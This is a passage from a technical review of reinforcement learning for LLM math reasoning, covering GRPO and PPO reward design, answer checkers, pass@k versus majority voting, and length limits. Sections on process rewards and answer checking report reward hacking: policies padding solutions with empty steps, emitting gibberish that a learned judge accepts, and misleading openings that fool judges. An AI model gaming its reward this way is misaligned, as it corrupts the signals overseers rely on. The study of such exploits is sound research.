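The reward model matters far more when every response in a group is correct, because the answer check alone then gives no signal. Suppose the reward model gives three of four correct responses a score of +2 and the fourth a score of −2. The combined rewards are 0.73 three times and 0.27 once, which gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Training pushes down the fourth response as hard as if it were the only wrong answer in the group. The size of the gap makes no difference here, because GRPO divides by the standard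 deviation. If the fourth response had scored +1.9, its advantage would still be −1.73.

Qwen2.5-Math sampled 32 responses per question, and groups in which all 32 are correct are rare early in training and common later. A policy that solves a question 62.5 percent of the time almost never gets all 32 right. At 95 percent, it does so in about 19 percent of groups, and at 98 percent in about half. As the policy improves on its training questions, more of the training signal therefore comes from the reward model's ranking of correct solutions.

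That ranking is only indirectly related to what the reward model learned. Yang and colleagues describe the model as giving finer feedback on reasoning quality and intermediate steps, but its labels came from final answers alone. It may still have learned something about reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step resembles many failed solutions, so it may receive a lower score. Uesato and colleagues had found this kind of effect on GSM8K. But a sound solution that uses an unusual method may also resemble failed ones, and the combined reward would then discourage it.

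The reward model ranks wrong responses too. In a group with no correct answer, the highest-scoring wrong response gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. This could help if the response is nearly right, but it could also reinforce a mistake. The choice of training questions made such groups rare.

### Which questions the team kept

Yang and colleagues took the questions for reinforcement learning from the reward model's training set. They had SFT models of different sizes write eight responses to each question and kept only questions with two to five correct responses. This left 66,000 questions, roughly one in nine if they started from the full set.

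The Qwen team excluded questions with more than five correct responses because they considered the model good enough at those already. They excluded questions with fewer than two because they thought the model lacked the basic ability to learn from them. Their stated goal was to make the model answer consistently on questions for which it could already produce a correct response. Havrilla and colleagues and Shao and colleagues had found this kind of gain in their own runs.

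The lower limit seems stricter than GRPO requires. A model that solves a question once in eight attempts averages four correct answers in a group of 32 responses, and only 1.4 percent of such groups contain no correct answer. Even at a success rate of 5 percent, 81 percent of groups contain at least one. GRPO gives these rare successes a large advantage, so the model could have learned from many of the questions the team removed, which were also the ones where it had the most room to improve.

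The lower limit has a benefit that Yang and colleagues do not mention. It removes most questions whose answer key is wrong or whose correct answer the checker cannot read. Such questions look unsolvable however well the model does, and they might otherwise train the policy towards wrong answers.

### Settings and final scores

| Setting | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per question | 32 | 32 |
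| Responses per training episode | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Batch size | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.001 | 0.001 |

In each episode, the 7B policy answered 128 questions and the 72B policy 64. If training used each response once, in batches of 512, the 7B model was updated eight times per episode and the 72B model four times. Because the policy changed between these updates, GRPO's clipping could have an effect, unlike in DeepSeekMath's run. The KL penalty was 40 times weaker than DeepSeekMath's and the 7B model's learning rate was ten times higher, so the policy could move further from the SFT model.

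One pass over the 66,000 questions gives 2.1 million responses, less than a quarter of the number in one pass of DeepSeekMath's training. Yang and colleagues do not state how many passes they made. They also trained the models on solutions that call a Python interpreter, but excluded the interpreter's output from the update, so each model learned only from text it had written.

The next table shows scores without tools. The finished models answered directly, with greedy decoding, while the base models had four worked examples in their prompts.

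| Size | MATH, base model (%) | MATH, finished model (%) | AIME 2024, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.8 | 75.8 | 3 of 30 |
| 7B | 55.4 | 83.6 | 5 of 30 |
| 72B | 66.8 | 85.9 | 9 of 30 |

The 7B model scored 28 points higher on MATH than its base model, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that gain. The result tables list the base and finished models but not the models after SFT alone, so they don't show how large that part is. In DeepSeekMath, GRPO accounted for 4.9 of the 15.5 points gained between the base and finished models. The share could easily be different for Qwen2.5-Math, whose SFT data had gone through more selection.

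A comparison with Qwen2-Math does not answer the question either. Qwen2-Math's finished 7B model scored 75.1 percent on MATH, 8.5 points below its successor, but the team trained both models with GRPO and changed the starting model, pretraining corpus, SFT data and reward model between the two generations.

Yang and colleagues show that the reward model was useful after training. They sampled eight solutions per problem and averaged accuracy over seven English benchmarks. For the 7B model, the average was 62.9 percent with a single greedy solution, 66.2 with majority voting and 68.9 when the reward model chose the solution. The advantage over voting was smaller for the 72B model, at 70.8 against 70.2 percent, and on the science and engineering part of MMLU the reward model did worse than voting by almost five points. Yang and colleagues took these results as a sign that the reward model could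 guide further reinforcement learning. But choosing among finished solutions is easier than guiding training, because the policy that wrote them is not adapting to the reward model's mistakes.

### Do reward models help during training?

Gao and colleagues tested whether adding a reward model to the answer check improves training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with PPO, using only the questions and final answers from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics datasets. In one run, the answer check was the only reward. Other runs added an outcome reward model or a process reward model. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and the learned rewards had a weight of 1.

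To train both reward models, Gao and colleagues had the larger Qwen2-7B-Instruct write 16 solutions per question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. For the process reward model, they used hard labels as in *Math-Shepherd*, with the 7B model writing eight endings for each step. The table gives greedy accuracy on MATH.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
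| Answer check | 30.58 |
| Answer check and outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Answer check and process reward model, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
| Answer check and normalized process rewards, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| Answer check and normalized process rewards, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |

The outcome reward model made practically no difference to accuracy, and solution length changed much as it did with the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because an outcome reward model estimates whether the answer is correct, which the answer check already determines without error during training.

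The process reward model did serious damage by rewarding empty steps. In one example, the policy has to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its solution opens with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which score 0.98 and 0.97 although they contain no mathematics. Later steps contain only a single word or an emoji and still score between 0.12 and 0.20. Because PPO adds up the rewards of all the steps, the solution collects a total of 146, and 39 empty steps at 0.13 each are enough to exceed the reward for a correct answer.

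Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem by adding nonsense steps or copies of a real step to an existing solution. Both raised the total reward far above the original's. They also normalized the step scores, as DeepSeekMath had, but this only delayed the collapse, possibly because a policy can still gain reward by adding steps that score above the average. The exploit is not inevitable, since Wang and colleagues had improved accuracy with PPO and step rewards in *Math-Shepherd*.

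### Limiting what extra steps can earn

Gao and colleagues propose two ways to stop a policy from profiting from extra steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r' = \min(r - \eta,\; 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, steps that score 0.95 and 0.85 add nothing to the total, and a step that scores 0.30 subtracts 0.50. An empty step that scores 0.13 subtracts 0.67, so padding a solution with empty steps now lowers its total.

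The other method, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. It ignores the last step's score because the answer check already covers the end of the solution. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Starting from any later step except the last, the remaining rewards also add up to that step's score, so a step gets credit for its own quality and not for the number of steps after it.

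On the 1.5B model, Clip reached 30.30 percent, Delta 30.68, and the two together 31.44, compared with 30.58 for the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues then used the combination on six models, including finished versions of Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math. The table shows accuracy on MATH, with greedy decoding before the slash and sampling at a temperature of 1 after it.

| Starting model | Before | Answer check | Answer check, Clip and Delta |
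|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 24.90 / 16.79 | 30.58 / 27.05 | 31.44 / 28.20 |
| Qwen2-Math 1.5B | 69.98 / 64.51 | 70.26 / 66.29 | 70.94 / 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 76.00 / 72.05 | 76.34 / 74.22 | 76.78 / 74.63 |
| Qwen2 7B | 57.54 / 48.27 | 60.14 / 56.39 | 60.54 / 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 75.30 / 72.09 | 76.42 / 73.12 | 76.00 / 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 83.30 / 52.76 | 83.16 / 79.95 | 83.38 / 81.22 |

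The process rewards raised greedy accuracy by less than one point for five models and lowered it for the sixth. Gao and colleagues report one result per setting, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Sampled accuracy improved more consistently, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. Batch size mattered at least as much as the process rewards. When Gao and colleagues used the answer check alone on Qwen2 7B, increasing the number of questions per batch from 1,024 to 4,096 raised greedy accuracy from 59.06 to 60.14 percent. Adding process rewards raised it by another 0.40 points.

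The four models from the mathematics series hardly improved under greedy decoding with any of these rewards. The Qwen team had already trained them with reinforcement learning, which had presumably captured most of the gain available from similar questions. Sampled accuracy did jump for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, but Gao and colleagues found that this model tended to produce strange characters at a temperature of 1, so further training mainly repaired a fault that doesn't appear under greedy decoding.

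### What these results mean for Qwen2.5-Math

Gao and colleagues' outcome reward is the most similar to Qwen2.5-Math's, and it had no effect, which is evidence against the idea that the reward model improved Qwen2.5-Math's policy. But the reward model's influence differed greatly between the two setups. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it could change a reward by about 1 point, when a correct answer was worth 5. In Qwen2.5-Math, whenever every answer in a group was correct, GRPO's normalization let small differences in the reward model's scores determine the whole update.

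The quality of the reward models may also have differed. Gao and colleagues built theirs from the same small model as the policy. The Qwen team had built Qwen2-Math's reward model from its 72B model, and it used one reward model for every policy size in Qwen2.5-Math. If the Qwen2.5-Math reward model was equally large, it may have recognised flaws that the smaller policies could not. An outcome reward model had slightly helped Havrilla and colleagues' 7B model, but the published scores don't show whether the reward model helped Qwen2.5-Math.

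The way Yang and colleagues combined the two signals has better support. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) reports that simply adding rule-based and learned rewards often makes training unstable, because errors in the learned scores can distort the result of the rule-based check. Its method keeps the learned scores within limits set by that result, much as the formula for Qwen2.5-Math does. On problems whose answers are hard to check, this method scored 56.5 percent, compared with 54.0 and 54.5 percent for training with two language models that judged the answers. These results favour limiting the learned scores over simply adding them, but they come from a setting where the answer check is unreliable.

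Many later projects dropped the reward model for tasks where a reliable check exists. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents this as the main idea behind training reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, and says this training no longer needs a reward model.

### Errors in the answer check

The formula for Qwen2.5-Math gives every response that the answer checker accepts a higher reward than any response it rejects, so the reward model cannot correct the checker's mistakes. For example, a correct response whose answer the checker fails to recognise gets a total reward of −0.27, even with a reward-model score of +2.

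Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often this happens. They collected responses to questions from four mathematics datasets and compared the verdicts of three rule-based checkers with those of GPT-4o, which agreed closely with human annotators. One checker came from the Qwen team's evaluation code, and Yang and colleagues say the checker they used in training was similar.

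Qwen's checker was almost always right when it accepted an answer. But on responses from a strong reasoning model, it accepted only 95 percent of the correct answers to MATH questions and 86 percent of those in Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. A simpler checker that mostly compares text accepted 92 and 78 percent. In a typical failure, the answer key has π/4 and the response has 45°. In another, the key has the symbol for the number of ways to choose four items from *n*, and the response has the equivalent fraction.

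Huang and colleagues found that such errors become more frequent as models get stronger, because stronger models solve questions with more complicated answers. The 2024 policies wrote shorter solutions and solved easier problems, so their checkers probably made fewer mistakes than these figures suggest. Checker errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of why the gains in 2024 were modest.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers measurably hurts the training of stronger models. Huang and colleagues trained the general Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, once with a rule-based checker and once with a hybrid that used a 1.5B language model to recheck every answer the rules rejected. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 55.0 percent with the rules and 57.3 percent with the hybrid. Rechecking made training about a quarter slower, but training longer with the rules alone did not close the gap.

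They then fine-tuned the 1.5B model to judge answers better. It recognised more correct answers in tests, but the policy trained with it as part of the reward peaked at only 55.6 percent. After about 450 training steps, the policy was producing outputs such as a single opening brace or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge accepted as correct. Its reward rose sharply while its real accuracy fell. This exploit depends on the judge being able to overturn a rejection. The reward model in Qwen2.5-Math cannot do that, so gibberish could at most rank higher among the wrong answers.

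Rule-based checkers also accept some wrong answers when the answers are complicated. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied graduate-level problems whose answers are objects such as equations, matrices and sets. It sampled 200 cases in which math-verify, a popular rule-based checker, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Math-verify had accepted the answer in half of them. Two human annotators agreed on 168 of the cases, and o3 was right in 94 percent of those, so many of the accepted answers must have been wrong. Math-verify also treated −4*n*i and −4i*n* as different because the symbols were ordered and typeset differently. The sample contains only disagreements, so it does not show how common either kind of error is.

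Researchers still disagree about which kind of learned judge is hardest to exploit. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that reward models that output only a score are easy to exploit because they do not reason before judging. Huang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they added a misleading opening to wrong answers, such as an assurance that the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 30 percent of these answers after writing out its reasoning. A 3B model that gives its verdict without reasoning accepted 0.2 percent, and a policy trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it. One difference is that Huang and colleagues' judges could compare each response with the correct answer, whereas a reward model like the one in Qwen2.5-Math receives only the question and the response.

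## How large were the gains, and what kind of gains were they?

In the runs of 2024, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 12 percentage points. In DeepSeekMath, it added about 5 points on MATH, a much harder benchmark. Most of the evidence suggests that the models became more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether such training can also enable models to solve problems they previously could not. An experiment from 2026 suggests that it can, but that models given ordinary training lose more solvable problems than they gain.

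### Points gained and errors removed

The table compares each model trained with reinforcement learning to a version that had only SFT. The last column shows how much the number of wrong answers fell. The Llama 2 rows come from Havrilla and colleagues, who used the answer check as the reward.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | SFT (%) | After RL (%) | Points gained | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
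| ReFT, prose | CodeLLAMA 7B | GSM8K | 43.59 | 53.30 | 9.7 | 17% |
| ReFT, programs | CodeLLAMA 7B | GSM8K | 63.68 | 75.28 | 11.6 | 32% |
| ReFT, prose | Galactica 6.7B | GSM8K | 42.68 | 48.14 | 5.5 | 10% |
| ReFT, programs | Galactica 6.7B | GSM8K | 58.83 | 68.91 | 10.1 | 24% |
| PPO | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 41 | 44 | 3 | 5% |
| PPO | Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 48 | 51 | 3 | 6% |
| Expert iteration | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 41 | 48 | 7 | 12% |
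| Expert iteration | Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 48 | 53 | 5 | 10% |
| GRPO, reward model | DeepSeekMath 7B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 | 5.3 | 31% |
| GRPO, reward model | DeepSeekMath 7B | MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 | 4.9 | 9% |
| GRPO, combined reward | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH | not published | 83.6 | unknown | unknown |

A gain of 10 to 12 points is large for GSM8K, especially since Luong and colleagues obtained it without any new questions. DeepSeekMath gained only 5.3 points on GSM8K, but it started much higher and removed about the same share of errors as the best ReFT run. On MATH it removed a much smaller share, and the trained model still failed on 2,415 of the 5,000 test problems.

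The gain on MATH also looks modest beside the gains from other methods. DeepSeekMath's base model solved 36.2 percent of MATH, compared with 14.3 percent for Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model of similar size. SFT then added 10.6 points, about twice as much as GRPO. After GRPO, Shao and colleagues raised accuracy further, from 51.7 to 60.9 percent, by taking a majority vote over 64 samples.

The open models of 2024 still could not solve most competition problems, and even the 72B version of Qwen2.5-Math solved fewer than a third of those in AIME 2024. By 2026, the best open reasoning models could solve most AIME problems.

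A later experiment gives some idea of how much the answer check alone can improve Qwen2.5-Math. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7B base model with GRPO on the MATH training questions, without SFT. Accuracy on MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems, rose from 64.5 to 77.5 percent. But the checker accepts only answers inside a box command, and Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gain from short runs to better presentation of answers. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 7.4 to 10.8 percent, or about one more problem out of 30.

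### Majority voting improved, but pass@k did not

To find out why GRPO had helped, Shao and colleagues drew repeated samples from DeepSeekMath 7B before and after reinforcement learning. On both GSM8K and MATH, maj@k rose but pass@k did not. They concluded that training seemed to have made correct answers more frequent among those the model already produced, without improving its fundamental capabilities.

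A majority vote can change without any new answer appearing. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 35 percent of the time. Over many samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If training changes these shares to 40 and 25 percent, the right answer wins. In both cases, at least one of 64 samples is almost certain to be correct.

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

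$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

| Probability *p* | One attempt | At least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 99.9% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 100.0% |

Raising a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1 to 0.6 adds only about a tenth of a point to pass@64 on that problem, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 41 points. With many attempts, pass@k therefore depends mainly on how many problems a model can solve at all. DeepSeekMath's flat pass@k means either that GRPO made few new problems solvable, or that the model lost about as many as it gained.

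Havrilla and colleagues found that PPO raised Llama 2 7B's maj@96 from 47 to 49 percent, while expert iteration raised it to 55 percent. Pass@96 also rose, by 5 points with PPO and 8 points with expert iteration.

The two findings are compatible because the models had been fine-tuned differently. In the Llama 2 model, most of PPO's rise in pass@96 only recovered variety lost during the longer warm start. Havrilla and colleagues attribute this recovery to the more diverse solutions that the model generated for its own training. DeepSeekMath's SFT data was far larger and more varied than GSM8K's written solutions, so its fine-tuning probably removed less variety and left less to recover. DeepSeekMath was also a much stronger model, so its pass@k had less room to rise on GSM8K. PPO likewise added only one point to the pass@96 of the stronger 13B Llama 2 model.

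### Could the base model already solve these problems?

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* examined the same question in many more models. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Another team had trained these models with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH training questions, starting from the base models without a warm start and rewarding only correct answers.

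Yue and colleagues gave each base model and its trained counterpart the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were better with one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained model solved.

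Average accuracy can rise while fewer problems remain solvable. Suppose a model solves nine problems 30 percent of the time and a tenth problem 5 percent of the time. Training raises the nine to 60 percent and lowers the tenth to zero. Average accuracy nearly doubles, from 27.5 to 54 percent, but pass@64 drops from 99.6 to 90 percent.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training to see when such losses occur. They trained the 7B Qwen2.5 base model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others. These are the results for GRPO, in percent:

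| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on the test problems and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. The next 300 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. DeepSeekMath's unchanged pass@k resembles the early part of this run. On MATH-500, pass@256 first rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent, then fell to 95.4.

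The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and single-attempt accuracy on the test problems ended between 23.8 and 28.1 percent. These results were all more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the trained models were still far from reliably solving every problem the base model could sometimes solve. If the same was true in 2024, switching between PPO and GRPO would not have made the gains much larger.

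Increasing the rollouts per question from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high *k*, but the base model still scored higher. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising, because a penalty for moving away from the base model should help preserve what that model can do. It means the KL penalties used in 2024 did not necessarily protect the range of problems a model could solve.

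Yue and colleagues checked whether the trained model's solutions were new by measuring their probability under the base model. On two AIME problems, the base model gave these solutions high probabilities, similar to those of its own most typical responses. Two problems are a very small sample, but *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the models' internal states. It reports that reinforcement learning changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors.

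Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and Yue and colleagues found that the resulting model had a clearly higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested. Reinforcement learning on a model's own samples doesn't draw on solutions from outside the model.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

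Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026, first released in June 2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' ability because it counts answers that are correct by luck. The effect can be large on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in 1,000, but 1,024 blind guesses have a 64 percent chance of including the right answer. Faulty reasoning that narrows down the plausible answers would do better than blind guessing.

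Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if a response had both the right answer and sound reasoning. They call this measure CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for chain of thought. To judge the reasoning, they used an 8B model that DeepSeek had trained on output from a version of R1. It checked each solution several times, and they compared results when at least one, most or all of the checks had to accept the reasoning.

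They applied the measure to Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. They saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues with ordinary pass@k, but with CoT-pass@k the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data was collected. It was smaller on MATH-500, because the base model could find sound solutions with enough attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

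Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves to check for lucky answers. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that each model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

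These AIME counts are too small to settle the question. Wen and colleagues cover far more solutions but use a model to judge them, and it could favour a trained model's tidy style over a base model's rougher work. They did read cases in which a few answers were right but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed with its verdicts. The models also differ in size, since Yue and colleagues' hand-checked AIME solutions came from 7B models and Wen and colleagues' solutions came from 32B ones.

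The objection probably matters less for the 2024 runs. Shao and colleagues measured pass@k on GSM8K and MATH, not AIME, and Wen and colleagues found a weaker effect on MATH-500. Correcting for lucky answers would therefore probably not turn DeepSeekMath's flat pass@k into a large improvement.

Wen and colleagues show theoretically that GRPO can make sound reasoning more common even though it rewards only the answer, a gain that accuracy and pass@k do not measure. Their main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose sound reasoning is right 90 percent of the time, faulty reasoning is right 10 percent of the time, and the policy reasons soundly in 30 percent of its responses. The average reward is then 0.34. A sound response has an average advantage of about +1.18 and a faulty one about −0.51, so training shifts probability towards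 sound reasoning, although some faulty responses earn a reward.

The effect is weaker where faulty reasoning often reaches the right answer, as in ReFT's multiple-choice questions. Uesato and colleagues also did not see it when they trained on final answers after SFT, though their method only imitated correct solutions, without penalizing wrong ones.

### Longer training and problems gained or lost

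Another objection to Yue and colleagues is that their training may have been too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested prolonged reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues observed new reasoning patterns after training, but acknowledged some loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped too early for the model to explore much.

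The 2024 runs trained only on mathematics, but not all of them were short. ReFT made 300 passes over the same GSM8K questions, and Havrilla and colleagues' PPO run stopped improving about a quarter of the way through. Training for longer on the same kind of question is therefore unlikely to have been enough.

The most detailed evidence on such repetition comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training questions for 20 passes, sampling eight responses per question with no KL penalty. Accuracy on new problems levelled off after about five passes, while accuracy on the training questions kept rising, from 68.7 to 77.1 percent. Between the fifth pass and the last, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks went from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. By the end, questions the model solved on at least seven of its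 eight attempts made up 64 percent of the training, up from 16 percent at the start.

They also followed individual problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. A falling pass@256 can therefore hide real gains. Some of the newly solved problems may have been ones that the base model could already solve very rarely, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256.

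*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how practice on solvable problems could make others solvable. Because errors accumulate, a small improvement in each step matters most in long solutions. If a model gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it completes a 20-step solution in only 0.08 percent of attempts, and its pass@256 is about 18 percent. If it improves to 90 percent per step, without learning any new kind of step, it succeeds in 12 percent of attempts, and its pass@256 is nearly 100 percent.

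GSM8K could hardly reveal this effect, since its problems take only two to eight steps. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time already completes a four-step solution in 24 percent of attempts. More reliable steps would raise its single-attempt accuracy a lot but barely change its pass@64, as Shao and colleagues observed.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) focuses on the losses. The problems at risk are those where the model sometimes finds the right answer but more often gives another. The paper proposes a training method that protects these problems and reports that most of the method's advantage comes from not losing them. The experiments cover one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

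Chen and colleagues instead tried to make more problems solvable by changing which questions the model was trained on. When they updated it only on questions with no correct answer in eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal on such questions, so they gave every wrong response a reward of −1 without normalizing within the group, which trained the model to make its failed attempts less likely.

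Their full method, Bayesian boundary gating, gives the most weight to questions that the policy has rarely or never solved in eight attempts and drops those it solves often. The table compares the method's results with GRPO's, in percent.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
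| Bayesian boundary gating | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

On AIME 2025, GRPO reduced the number of problems solved at least once from 16 to 14, while the new method raised it to 19 but had slightly lower accuracy on single attempts. Chen and colleagues tested only 7B-scale models and one training set, and the three-problem gain could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated.

If the finding holds more generally, it helps explain what kind of gains the 2024 runs could make. For example, the Qwen team filtered out the kind of training questions that widened the model's range in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and kept those on which a model mainly becomes more consistent.

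## Which training settings kept the answers short?

The limit on response length, the warm start, the KL penalty and the choice of questions could each have kept the 2024 models' solutions short, regardless of what the models were capable of. The warm start mattered in nearly every run, because it made checking and backtracking rare before reinforcement learning began. The length limits in ReFT and DeepSeekMath ruled out chains of thousands of tokens but left room for brief checks. The KL penalty was probably a serious obstacle to longer solutions only in the PPO runs with a β of 0.05. On easy questions, the models had little to gain from writing more.

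### Token limits

ReFT stopped every sampled solution at 700 tokens and DeepSeekMath at 1,024. Yang and colleagues do not report a limit for the reinforcement-learning stage of Qwen2.5-Math, but they report a sequence length of 4,096 tokens for SFT and a context of about the same size for mathematical pretraining, so none of the model's earlier mathematical training included longer texts. Havrilla and colleagues do not list a limit among their PPO settings.

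A response that reaches the length limit ends before its final answer, so the answer check has nothing to compare. ReFT gives such a response a reward of 0 and a wrong number a reward of 0.1. A policy near the limit therefore gets a higher reward for guessing a number than for continuing its reasoning until it is cut off.

A tight length limit can make training favour a less accurate way of solving problems. Suppose direct solutions are right 50 percent of the time, and longer solutions with checks would be right 60 percent of the time if they could finish. If only half of the longer solutions finish, they earn the full reward 30 percent of the time, so training favours the direct ones. The longer solutions earn more reward only if more than 83 percent of them fit within the limit. Even then, the ones that fit tend to be the shortest, so training would still shorten them.

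DeepSeekMath used a reward model, so unfinished responses did not automatically fail. A reward model that scores whole solutions would probably rate them low, but one that scores steps could rate them well if the steps were sound. Either way, the policy could not learn how to continue past 1,024 tokens, because no response in training ran longer than that.

The length limits ruled out chains of reasoning thousands of tokens long, but they left room for a model to solve a problem, check the result and start again several times. Reference solutions to the hardest MATH problems average about 160 tokens, so six would fit within DeepSeekMath's limit. More than nine average GSM8K solutions would fit within ReFT's limit.

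Something other than the length limit seems to have kept solutions well below it. If the limit had been the only obstacle, solutions should have grown until many were cut off. Neither Luong and colleagues nor Shao and colleagues report such growth, and the one solution that Luong and colleagues follow through training became shorter.

### How the objectives treat length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a long solution gets a weaker training signal. If a 1,000-token solution succeeds because the model checked its work, the token that began the check gets a fifth of the reinforcement it would get in a 200-token solution. If the check fails, that token likewise gets a fifth of the penalty. The averaging therefore makes the model slower to learn a useful longer style but doesn't push it away from that style.

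ReFT may have discouraged length more directly. Its formulas, taken literally, multiply the value of a future reward by 0.95 for every token before it. A correct answer 50 tokens away would then be worth 7.7 percent of its full value, and one 100 tokens away 0.6 percent, which would favor short solutions. However, Luong and colleagues describe a different parameter, which they set to 1, as the discount on rewards. If that description is right, a late reward keeps its full value and discounting does not favor short solutions.

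### The warm start and rare behaviour

SFT on direct solutions teaches a model to go straight from the question to the answer. The solutions used to fine-tune DeepSeekMath cannot have been very long. Shao and colleagues packed 776,000 examples into sequences of about 4,000 tokens and trained for 500 steps of 256 sequences each. If training covered every example at least once, the examples averaged at most about 680 tokens, including the question.

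Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy samples. Suppose that after the warm start, one response in 1,000 checks its work at length. The chance that a group of *G* responses contains at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.999^{G}$$

If one in a thousand sampled solutions is long, about 6 percent of DeepSeekMath's groups of 64 would contain a long solution, compared with 0.4 percent of the groups of four that Havrilla and colleagues used with PPO. In the other groups, training compares short solutions only with one another.

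Over a whole run, even a rare style turns up fairly often. One pass of DeepSeekMath's training would contain about 9,200 such responses, and Havrilla and colleagues' full PPO run about 256. But a simplified calculation, made here and not taken from these papers, shows why they might have had little effect. Let *q* be the share of long responses, *a*_L their accuracy and *a*_S the accuracy of short ones. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of choosing the long style, the average policy gradient on it is

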